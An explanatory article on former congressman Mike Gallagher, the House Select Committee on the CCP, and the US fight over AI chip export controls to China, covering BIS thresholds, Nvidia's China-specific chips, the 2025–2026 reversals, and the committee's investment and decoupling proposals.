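# Mike Gallagher on US-China AI competition and chip export controls

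## Who Mike Gallagher is and what his China committee could do

Mike Gallagher, born in 1984, is an American foreign-policy specialist and a former Republican congressman from Green Bay, Wisconsin. He served in the House of Representatives from January 2017 to April 2024, and in January 2023 he became the first chairman of its select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, or CCP (the Select Committee). He now runs the defense business of Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. He believes that the United States is in a contest with the CCP that it must win, that artificial intelligence is central to that contest, and that Washington should deny China advanced chips, American capital and Americans' data.

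His record on AI is unusual for a legislator. A Commerce Department agency writes the rules on chip exports, and the committee he led could neither write them nor send a bill to the House floor. So most of his work on chips was trying to get other people to act.

### Iraq, the Cold War and Congress

Gallagher was a Marine Corps intelligence officer from 2006 to 2013. He deployed twice to Anbar province in western Iraq, where he commanded intelligence teams, according to the US Export-Import Bank's biography, *Mike Gallagher*. On the second deployment, in 2008, he took over from a team led by Matt Pottinger, who later became President Trump's deputy national security adviser and wrote about China with Gallagher in 2024.

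Little in Gallagher's early career concerned China. He studied Arabic at Princeton, and after the Marines he was the lead Republican aide for the Middle East on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. When he later turned to China, he seems to have approached it through the Cold War. In 2015 he finished a doctorate at Georgetown University on how American strategy toward the Soviet Union changed under Truman and Eisenhower.

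The comparison was still in use eight years later. Gallagher (2023) began *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*, his speech for creating the committee, with George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union. Kennan had called the Soviet threat the greatest task American diplomacy had ever faced, and Gallagher called the CCP a greater one because of its aggression, its economic strength and "our unique economic entanglement with it". That entanglement weakens the analogy. The Soviet Union traded little with the United States, so restricting technology sales to it cost American companies little. China is a large customer of the American chip industry, so denying it chips takes revenue from the companies whose lead the policy is supposed to protect.

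### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Before the Select Committee, Gallagher's main work on technology and security was the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which he co-chaired from 2019 to 2021 with Angus King, an independent senator from Maine. Congress created the commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 to develop a strategy for defending the United States against serious cyberattacks. Its members were four legislators, four senior officials and six people from outside government. It was named after Project Solarium, a 1953 exercise in which Eisenhower had three teams argue for rival policies toward the Soviet Union.

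The commission's March 2020 report addressed a gap in deterrence. Fear of retaliation had probably held back catastrophic attacks but had done little against the steady theft and sabotage that stays below the level of war and costs the attacker almost nothing. The report proposed "layered cyber deterrence". The first layer shapes behaviour. The United States and its allies agree on what states may do in cyberspace and back this with diplomacy, sanctions and prosecutions. The second layer denies benefits. Government and private companies secure the most important networks and plan for quick recovery, so that a successful attack gains less. The third layer imposes costs, which requires the means to retaliate and a credible readiness to use them. All three layers rested on "defend forward", a Pentagon idea that American forces should find and disrupt hostile operations before they reach their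 targets.

Unlike most commissions, this one got much of what it wanted. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which Congress passed over President Trump's veto, contained about two dozen of its proposals. The best known created the National Cyber Director, a Senate-confirmed White House official who coordinates cyber policy across agencies. Others allowed the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to hunt for intruders on other agencies' networks and required a plan for restarting the economy after a major attack. A 2022 law adopted another proposal, requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents. Congress did not adopt the proposal to give each chamber a single cybersecurity committee in place of the many that share the subject.

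The commission asked for a national strategy to secure trusted sources of communications equipment and electronics, and it followed this with a separate paper on supply chains in October 2020. It worried mainly that American networks would depend on parts from China and that China could cut the supply. In 2023 Gallagher took up a different problem, which was what China could buy from the United States. AI was a side issue for the commission. Congress had given that subject to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the same act.

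### Compute, chips and export controls

The argument over chips rests on how developers build AI models. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run such models.

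A rough calculation shows why one chip, or a hundred, will not do. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every fragment of text. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion fragments:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations.

Nvidia's A100, the leading data-centre chip of that year, can in theory do 312 trillion such operations a second, but in practice it manages perhaps 40 percent of that. A single A100 would need about 80 years to train GPT-3. A thousand could finish in a month if they exchanged intermediate results fast enough that none sat idle. Leading models since then have used hundreds of times more compute than GPT-3. The speed of the chips and of the links between them therefore matters, and a country that can get only slower chips needs more of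 them, more electricity and more engineering to do the same training.

Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the American controls on most commercial technology with military uses. BIS keeps the lists, decides on licence applications together with other departments, and investigates violations. Its authority comes from a 2018 law that gives it wide discretion, so it can tighten or loosen a control without a new vote in Congress. The rules can also cover goods made abroad with American technology, which is very important for AI chips because Nvidia designs them in California and has most of them made in Taiwan.

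One of the bureau's tools is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which US goods may be sold only under licence. BIS added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019. The list identifies organisations by name, so a listed buyer can try to get around it by using a new company or a middleman.

The rules that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 were broader. They restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to any buyer in China. They also restricted sales of the tools for making advanced chips, so that Chinese factories could not replace what Nvidia no longer sold. BIS justified the rules by pointing to the use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and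 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible.

A Democratic administration issued the October 2022 rules three months before the Select Committee existed. Gallagher, who did not originate the policy, pressed for a tighter version of it in letters in 2023.

### A committee without bills

Gallagher had wanted a China committee for much the same reason that the Solarium Commission wanted a cybersecurity committee. Responsibility was scattered across the House, and he thought a single body could make policy more coherent. The China Task Force of 2020 was an earlier attempt, but it had only Republican members. Michael McCaul, who had chaired the task force, presented the new committee as a continuation of that work and a chance for Democrats to join an effort they had previously declined to join, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Applauds Creation of House Select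 Committee on China* (2023).

On 10 January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create the committee, with 219 Republicans and 146 Democrats in favour, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Tuesday, January 10th, 2023* (2023). The Jerusalem Post's *New US House creates committee focused on competing with China* reported that all the no votes came from Democrats, some of whom feared the panel would be partisan. Judy Chu, who chaired the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus (CAPAC), kept the caucus neutral and warned of risks in a CAPAC statement (2023). Gallagher addressed both concerns in his floor speech. He promised to work with Democrats, arguing that only bipartisan work would last, and distinguished the Chinese Communist Party from the Chinese people, "with whom we have no quarrel".

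The committee's membership gave that promise some support. The House first provided for 16 members, seven of them named after consultation with the Democratic leader. Within the month, *H. Res. 78* (2023) raised those numbers to 24 and 11, which kept the Republican majority at two. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois became the senior Democrat.

The Select Committee could only investigate and recommend policy. Its founding resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), gave it "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution". A House bill normally goes to a standing committee, which may hold hearings on it, amend it and vote to send it to the full House. A bill on export controls would have to pass through the Foreign Affairs Committee, under McCaul, whatever the Select Committee recommended.

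Apart from those limits, the resolution gave the committee the powers of a standing committee, which under House rules include subpoenaing witnesses and documents. The Select Committee on the CCP's current *Committee Rules* still have a section on subpoenas. The committee could also study intelligence agencies' sources and methods where they related to China, attach classified annexes to its reports, and ask federal agencies to lend it staff at no charge. It had to submit all policy recommendations to the relevant standing committees by the end of 2023, and any legislative proposal within 30 days of its adoption.

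Such a body can change policy in two main ways. The first is through other committees. The Select Committee investigates, publishes its findings and hands a proposal to a committee with jurisdiction, which takes it up. Select Committee members can also introduce bills in their own names, as Gallagher did with the law to force the sale of TikTok. The second way is through the executive branch, which matters most for chips. BIS can change its rules under existing law, so if the committee sends a letter identifying a gap and proposing a remedy, the agency is free to adopt it at once. The agency may ignore the letter. But a letter from the chairman and the senior Democrat together is also a warning that both parties might write a stricter rule into law, and a public hearing or a subpoena can increase the pressure to act.

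Charles Hutzler, a journalist who spent 25 years reporting from China, assessed the committee favourably in ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024). He wrote that its scrutiny had put Wall Street and Silicon Valley on notice about their investments in China, and that its investigations had led the Department of Homeland Security to step up inspections of small packages, which could carry goods made with forced labour. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, and Michael Wessel reached a similar view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* (November 2026). They wrote that freedom from jurisdiction and bill-drafting had let the committee give the rest of Congress a "jump start" on several matters, including limits on American investment in Chinese technology and the BIOSECURE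 Act, a measure against certain Chinese biotechnology companies.

These are informed judgments, and Doshi's deserves some weight because he worked in the administration that the committee was trying to push. But they do not separate the committee's effect from other causes. Agencies and standing committees were already working on several of the same problems. If an agency acts after receiving a letter, the timing alone does not prove that the letter was the cause, and this applies to the chip letters.

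Doshi and Wessel also think it is fair to criticize the committee for overlapping with Foreign Affairs and Armed Services. The House re-established it in 2025 with a new investigative jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. But Democrats won the House in the 2026 midterm elections and will decide in January 2027 whether to keep the committee. Gallagher's successor as chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, has asked them to keep it. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), he cited its work with other committees and with "administrations of both parties".

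### Departure and present post

Gallagher announced on 10 February 2024 that he would not seek a fifth term. Four days earlier he had angered his party by voting against the impeachment of Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary. He denied that the backlash had influenced him and said the founders never meant electoral politics to be a career (Richmond, *Gallagher announces he won't run for US House seat in 2024*, 2024). On 22 March he announced that he would leave early, on 19 April, which would leave House Republicans with a one-vote margin (Axios, *House GOP will face one-vote majority as another Republican plans exit*, 2024).

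Gallagher later gave a more personal reason for leaving. On 30 December 2023 an anonymous caller told the local sheriff that Gallagher had been shot and his family taken hostage, and armed police went to the house. In an interview summarised in The Hill's *Former rep points to swatting incident in decision to leave Congress*, he said this was when the family felt it had to step back from politics. He also complained that Congress had become a "green room" for cable news. The hoax came more than five weeks before the impeachment vote, which fits his denial, though the quarrel may still have made leaving easier.

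Gallagher resigned with effect from 5 pm on Wednesday 24 April 2024, the day President Biden signed the TikTok law, according to his resignation letter in the Congressional Record (2024). The 20 April date given elsewhere reflects a plan to stay for a Saturday vote on aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Office of the Clerk's *Offices of the Eighth Congressional District of Wisconsin to Remain Open* (2024) gives 25 April, but the letter is the better authority. In May the Chinese foreign ministry announced sanctions against him for interfering in China's internal affairs.

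Gallagher started at Palantir in June 2024, and in August the company confirmed that he would run its defense business and be responsible for finding contracts and guiding research, according to Axios' *Palantir hires China hawk Mike Gallagher* (2024). He is still Palantir's head of defense and is also a distinguished fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Mike Gallagher* and the Export-Import Bank's biography both list the two posts. Since leaving Congress, he has argued for military competition with China while working for a company that sells to the Pentagon.

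## The push to tighten controls on AI chips

In 2023 Gallagher signed three letters asking the Biden administration to go further than the October 2022 rules. By the end of that year he had most of what he wanted on the chips themselves. He got much less on cloud computing, sanctions and chip design. Since 2025 the Trump administration has loosened some of the limits on chips.

### The July letter and the A800

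The October 2022 rules covered a chip only if it reached two limits at once. The first was on computing power. BIS multiplied the operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and set the limit at 4,800. The second was on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and BIS set that limit at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Its links run at exactly 600, and it does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

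312 × 16 = 4,992.

The rules covered only chips that reached the limits for both computing power and link speed, so Nvidia could avoid them by reducing either one. It offered Chinese customers the A800, which kept all of the A100's computing power but slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second.

The slower links were only a small handicap for the buyer. If a cluster of A100s spends 10 percent of its time waiting for data to cross these links, the same job takes about 5 percent longer on A800s, because the waiting takes one and a half times as long. If the waiting took up 30 percent of the time, the job would take 15 percent longer. Engineers can hide much of the delay by having the chips calculate while the data moves.

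On 28 July 2023 Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi (2023) wrote to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, about such workarounds. They called the October rule a landmark and asked her to lower the 600 threshold far enough "to prevent clever engineering". They also asked her to consider how to stop Chinese firms from renting the computing power they could not buy.

The first request had a weakness, because if BIS had lowered the threshold to 400, Nvidia could have sold a chip with links at 390. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi seem to have seen this problem, because they wanted the change made together with "other relevant parameters". BIS was already looking at those. According to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail, officials had been considering a limit on processing speed alone since at least June, and the two lawmakers wanted to keep a limit on the links as well. The chief executives of Nvidia,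 Intel and Qualcomm had been in Washington the week before to discuss China policy with officials.

BIS chose to regulate chips by processing speed. It announced new rules on 17 October 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which covers AI chips, took effect on 17 November. BIS dropped the interconnect limit but kept the threshold of 4,800, now expressed as total processing performance, and applied it to any chip regardless of interconnect speed. The A800 scores 4,992, the same as the A100, so its redesign no longer kept it outside the controls.

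BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have split a banned design into smaller chips and sold more of them. BIS restricted any chip with a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Half an A100 would score only 2,496 for total processing performance, but it would also have half the area, so its density would stay at about 6.0 and it would still be restricted.

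So Gallagher got the result he wanted by a better method than the one he had proposed. His letter probably deserves little credit for this, since officials had been working on the idea before he wrote, but it may have helped them resist the industry's lobbying.

### The October letter and SMIC

Gallagher's second letter was much angrier. In August 2023 Huawei had released a phone whose processor came from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre process, which was more advanced than American officials had hoped to allow. On 6 October Gallagher and Michael McCaul wrote to Jake Sullivan at the White House, in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023). They argued that export controls were sound but that the bureaucracy "is failing export controls". They also wrote that BIS listened more to the companies it regulates than to Congress.

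They also claimed that BIS's lack of resolve had left SMIC "more advanced than any current U.S.-based foundry". A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and by that definition the claim was defensible. GlobalFoundries, the main American foundry, had given up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Samsung's Texas factory made older types, and the Taiwanese company TSMC had not yet opened its factory in Arizona. But Intel's factories in Oregon and Arizona were making processors of roughly the same class as SMIC's, in far larger numbers. Intel barely counted as a foundry because it made them almost entirely for itself, but leaving Intel out makes American manufacturing look further behind than it was.

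The causal part of the claim is weaker. Gallagher and McCaul listed decisions going back to 2007 by which BIS had eased SMIC's access to American tools. These decisions probably helped SMIC, but they do not explain why American foundries had not advanced. GlobalFoundries dropped out because the next generation of factories cost too much. The comparison is also out of date, because TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024.

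The first of the letter's four demands was that BIS update and finalize the October 2022 rules. BIS announced the update 11 days later, too soon for the letter to have prompted it.

The second was for full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei. These would freeze the companies' American assets and cut them off from the dollar system, a far harsher penalty than being on the Entity List, as both already were. The US government does not appear to have imposed them.

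The third was to require licences for cloud computing services. Export controls traditionally apply when an item crosses a border, which doesn't happen when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia. David Feith handled technology policy on Trump's National Security Council and is now at the Hudson Institute, where Gallagher is also a fellow. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the Biden administration restricted remote access in its last days and that the Trump administration undid this without offering a replacement. He asked the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would change the export-control law itself.

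The fourth demand concerned the Unverified List, which names buyers whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to check. Under BIS's own policy, a firm still unchecked after 60 days was supposed to move to the Entity List. Gallagher and McCaul pointed out that BIS had just removed 27 firms from the Unverified List after an average of 728 days. BIS said it had verified them by then, which answers part of the complaint but doesn't explain the two-year wait. There is no clear sign that BIS has enforced the deadline more strictly since, and Feith testified that BIS was on track in 2026 to make the fewest additions to the Entity List in a decade.

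### Open-source chip design

The third letter concerned a harder problem, China's use of RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor follows. Anyone may design a chip around RISC-V without paying Arm or Intel, whose rival standards are proprietary. On 2 November 2023 Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi, Senator Marco Rubio and 14 other members of the House asked Raimondo to use export controls against Chinese exploitation of the standard, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (2023). They feared that China would use it to get around Western dominance of chip design, and wanted the United States and its allies to keep collaborating without China benefiting.

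Controls on RISC-V seem unlikely to work because the standard is public, and the foundation that maintains it moved to Switzerland in 2020 partly to avoid such disputes. Even if a control stopped American engineers from working with Chinese ones, Chinese engineers could still read what is already published. American companies that use RISC-V might then lose their say in its development. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, and no control seems to have followed.

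| Demand | Result | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the 600 GB/s threshold (July) | Partly adopted | BIS replaced it in October 2023 with limits on processing power and density |
| Restrict cloud access (July, October) | Not adopted in lasting form | Trump administration undid the Biden restriction; a new one may pass with the defense bill |
| Update the October 2022 rules (October) | Adopted, as interim rules | In force since November 2023; BIS eased them for some chips in January 2026 |
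| Blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei (October) | Not adopted | Entity List restrictions continue |
| Enforce the 60-day rule (October) | No clear sign of adoption | New Entity List additions are few |
| Control work on RISC-V (November) | Not adopted | No control after a Commerce review |

### What the H20 revealed

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under the new limits. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of 2,368. BIS also required exporters to report a lower tier of chips before selling them to China, and that tier began at 2,400 for chips of the H20's density.

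The H20 has only about 15 percent of the computing power of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. But it has more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory, with 4.0 terabytes per second compared with the H100's 3.35. BIS had set no limit on memory bandwidth for AI chips.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is answering users. To produce each new fragment of text, the chip has to read through the model's parameters again. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. Memory speed therefore puts a ceiling on how fast one chip can write for one user:

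H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 fragments a second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 fragments a second

On this measure the H20 is the better chip. Its advantage shrinks when it serves many users at once, because it can then read the parameters once for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The H20 is also poor for training. But by 2025 developers were building models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which made fast reading from memory more valuable than it had been when BIS wrote the rules.

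The table compares the four chips. The figures are Nvidia's, except the H200's processing score, which comes from *BIS Reverses Course*, a guide to the 2026 rule by the data-centre company Introl.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 |

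### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Nvidia had not weakened the H200 for the Chinese market. Its performance score is more than three times the 2023 limit and almost seven times that of the H20.

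The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips. Now it would judge each application on its merits if the chip scored under 21,000 and had memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS had finally added memory bandwidth to its test, though the limit was well above the H200's bandwidth. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders. They could ship China no more than half as many units as they had shipped to American customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips first. Buyers had to screen remote users.

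The day before, Gallagher's co-author Matt Pottinger attacked the policy in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, published it in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). Pottinger compared selling H200s to selling China the propulsion systems that keep American submarines quiet. He said the chips would help China with nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance, and would help its companies take business from American ones. He called the licence conditions a valiant effort by some at Commerce, but not nearly enough. The submarine comparison is too strong, because Nvidia sells H200s to ordinary businesses around the world, and Pottinger listed military uses without estimating how much the chips would add to any of them. His commercial argument is easier to support, because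 Chinese developers complain that they lack computing power.

Feith testified in June that China had received no H200 chips as of April. He thought this might be due to Beijing's own resistance as well as American strictness, since some Chinese officials wanted the country's developers to use Huawei chips.

Another gap had opened in May 2025, when the administration stopped enforcing a Biden rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. That rule had absorbed the older restrictions on Chinese companies outside China. According to Feith, Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore could then apparently buy Blackwells, the generation after the H200. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that such sales need a licence. John Moolenaar welcomed this in a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP on 2 June, arguing that a Chinese company is subject to the CCP's security laws wherever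 it operates.

### The November dispute in Congress

In July, Chow (2026) reported a move in Congress to write chip limits into law by adding three export-control measures to the annual defense bill (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Then a scandal at Nvidia made the measures much harder to oppose. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair. The woman was reportedly an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, and the US government believes she spied for China (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026). Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later with Trump's backing (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress*, 2026). Moolenaar's committee joined the Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees in summoning him.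 Huang told them under oath that Nvidia had obeyed the export laws and that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Associated Press, in ABC News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers*, 2026). He admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia had not known (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

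The administration was not persuaded that it needed tighter rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). But on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott's approval was the last that supporters needed to attach the bills to the defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

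The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and address Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad. Its champion is Jim Banks, now a senator, who signed the RISC-V letter with Gallagher in 2023. The Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips, and the MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking tools. None of the three bills had become law by 4 December. If they pass, Congress will have met Gallagher's request on cloud computing by statute, more than three years after he made it.

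### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls point first to the gap between American and Chinese chips. Feith cited estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which put American output in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000.

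These figures come from people who favour controls, and Pottinger and Feith relied on some of the same work, so their testimonies are not independent. But even if Huawei made five times the higher estimate, it would reach only about 12 percent of American output. Chinese developers describe the same shortage. Pottinger noted that at a Beijing summit in January 2026, Alibaba's Lin Junyang put the chance of a Chinese company leading AI within five years at 20 percent at most.

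Nvidia counters that controls give Chinese rivals a protected market. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* quotes a New York Times summary of Huang's view that blocking Nvidia would surrender the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese products that can now do much of what Nvidia's chips do. The United States would then lose influence, since developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software depend on an American company. Feith replied that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without any comparable American controls. Those examples show that Beijing seeks self-reliance even without controls, but controls may still be speeding that up, since a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has an obvious reason to buy from Huawei.

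Both sides tend to discuss two kinds of control together. Controls on chipmaking tools limit how many chips Huawei can get made, while controls on finished chips determine whether Nvidia may fill the shortage. Nvidia's argument is about the second kind, but the first kind weakens it for now, because Huawei can hardly benefit from a protected market while it lacks the factories to supply it. Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at the same summit that production capacity was the main bottleneck. Nvidia's argument gets stronger over time, because guaranteed customers give Chinese chipmakers money and a reason to expand. Pottinger says Beijing is adding nearly $70 billion in subsidies.

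The best evidence against the controls is that Chinese models nearly caught up despite the country's shortage of chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. It was built on DeepSeek's V3 model, which the company reported training on 2,048 H800s. But the H800 was an H100 with slower links, made for China in the same way as the A800, and it was legal to sell there until the October 2023 rules. DeepSeek's success is therefore evidence that the first version of the rules was too weak, as Gallagher had said in July 2023, and weaker evidence about the later version.

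Evidence from newer models is harder to interpret. Feith cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power through 2025, and he said Chinese developers were copying American models' abilities by training on those models' answers. If he is right, a good Chinese model may depend heavily on American technology that the controls failed to keep out of China. He counted the smuggling as proof that the controls hurt China, but it also shows that chips still get through. Buyers who get them lose money and time but can still train a model.

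The H200 was a partial test of Nvidia's claim about influence. Washington reopened the market, but Beijing held back for months. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said in January 2026 that China's determination to innovate independently "will remain unwavering" even with Nvidia's chips. Huang could fairly reply that years of American restrictions had taught Beijing not to rely on an American supplier. If so, lifting the controls now would restore little of the influence he says they took away.

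## American investment, TikTok and the plan for selective decoupling

In his chip letters, Gallagher sought to keep American technology out of China. The plan his committee adopted on 12 December 2023 also covered trade, investment, research and apps. It amounts to selective decoupling, or cutting economic ties with China in chosen sectors while leaving others open.

### Reset, Prevent, Build

In *Reset, Prevent, Build*, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) argued that China had begun decoupling long before, on its own terms, by spending two decades making itself less dependent on the United States and the United States more dependent on China. The committee had seen the result in a war game in New York with bankers and retired officers. The players tried to deter an attack on Taiwan with financial sanctions and found that the sanctions would do enormous damage to the United States.

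The plan for selective decoupling has three parts. "Reset" would use tariffs and disclosure rules to reduce American reliance on Chinese goods. "Prevent" would stop American money and technology from strengthening China's military and police. "Build" would fund research, training and new supplies of minerals and medicines, partly with allies. The parts depend on each other because a country can only stop buying Chinese minerals if someone else produces them, and denying China technology has little lasting benefit unless American technology keeps improving.

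The committee counted "nearly 150" recommendations, while the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The China Select Committee proposes comprehensive 2024 US economic strategy*, counted more than 160. There are 130 numbered items and about three dozen lettered sub-points, so the total depends on which of these one counts.

On AI, the committee wanted the Commerce Department to write rules on risk assessment, safeguards, monitoring after release and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. A panel of four departments could also restrict the open release of an advanced model's weights (its trained parameters), training data and "transformer architecture" if the model could do tasks relevant to national security. Restricting weights could work because a developer who has not published them still controls who uses the model. But it is too late to restrict the basic transformer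 design, which Google researchers published in 2017.

On chips, the committee repeated Gallagher's request for limits on cloud computing and asked for export controls that would apply to every buyer in China. It also wanted import duties on "legacy" chips, the older types that go into cars and appliances and cost about 50 cents each on average. It feared that China would dominate this market and gain leverage over everyone who needs the chips. But most Chinese legacy chips that enter the United States arrive inside finished products, so a duty on bare chips would not cover them.

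The most disputed proposal was to move China to a new tariff column. Since 2001 China has had permanent normal trade relations, which give it the same basic tariff rates as most other countries. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Statement on Select Committee Report Recommendations Released December 12* (2023) thanked the committee for changing its draft on this point but had doubts about the new column. In CSIS's *Assessing the Select Committee’s Report on Economic Competition with China*, Emily Benson thought the new column would in effect revoke normal trade relations anyway, and expected prices to rise for everything from industrial inputs to consumer goods. The committee conceded that its plan would have costs but did not estimate them.

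Several members shared these worries. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted to "derisk but not decouple" and feared retaliation. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, worried about farm exports. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, objected to industrial policy, though Johnson voted yes. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *House China Committee Agrees On Key Principles, But Disagrees On Decoupling* reported that everyone in the room supported the plan, but accounts differ on whether the vote was unanimous.

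The table follows eight of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force the sale of TikTok or ban it | Law in April 2024; partial sale in January 2026 |
| Restrict investment in China by sector | Treasury rule in force from January 2025; law in December 2025 |
| Stop federal agencies buying Chinese drones | Law in December 2023 |
| Fund the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from US networks | Congress provided the money in December 2024 |
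| Reduce duty-free treatment of small packages | Trump ended it for China in May 2025 |
| Put duties on legacy chips | Existing tariff on Chinese chips doubled to 50 percent in January 2025; a further duty stands at zero until June 2027 |
| Move China to a new tariff column | Not adopted; Trump raised tariffs by executive action |
| Limit open release of powerful AI models | Not adopted |

The committee cannot take credit for all of these successes. The drone ban was already in that year's defense bill when the committee endorsed it, and it became law ten days later.

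### The venture capital investigation

In July 2023 Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi began investigating four American venture capital firms: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures and Walden International. They added Sequoia Capital in October. The House Select Committee on the CCP published their findings on 8 February 2024 in *The CCP’s Investors* (2024). The five firms had invested more than $1.9 billion in AI companies that the committee tied to the Chinese military, surveillance or human rights abuses, and more than $1 billion in Chinese chip companies. In its press release, the committee (2024) put the chip figure at $1.2 billion.

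The firms listed their investments in the two sectors and gave details of some of them. Committee staff interviewed executives and searched Chinese press reports, company websites and military contract awards. The best evidence came from the firms' investment memos, which show what they knew when they invested. Walden invested about $66 million in Intellifusion, a facial recognition company. Its memo listed the company's expansion into Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs on a huge scale, as a "pro".

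The clearest military case is 4Paradigm, a Beijing AI company that sold command decision-making software to the Chinese army's Armored Forces Academy. Sequoia's Chinese arm invested about $81 million in the company from 2015 and kept its stake. About $76 million of that came from funds in renminbi, the Chinese currency, which Sequoia told the committee had no American investors. The other $5 million or so came from a dollar fund with American investors. The committee counted both because the two kinds of fund shared managers, contacts and a name. That total fairly measures Sequoia's involvement but greatly overstates how much American money 4Paradigm received.

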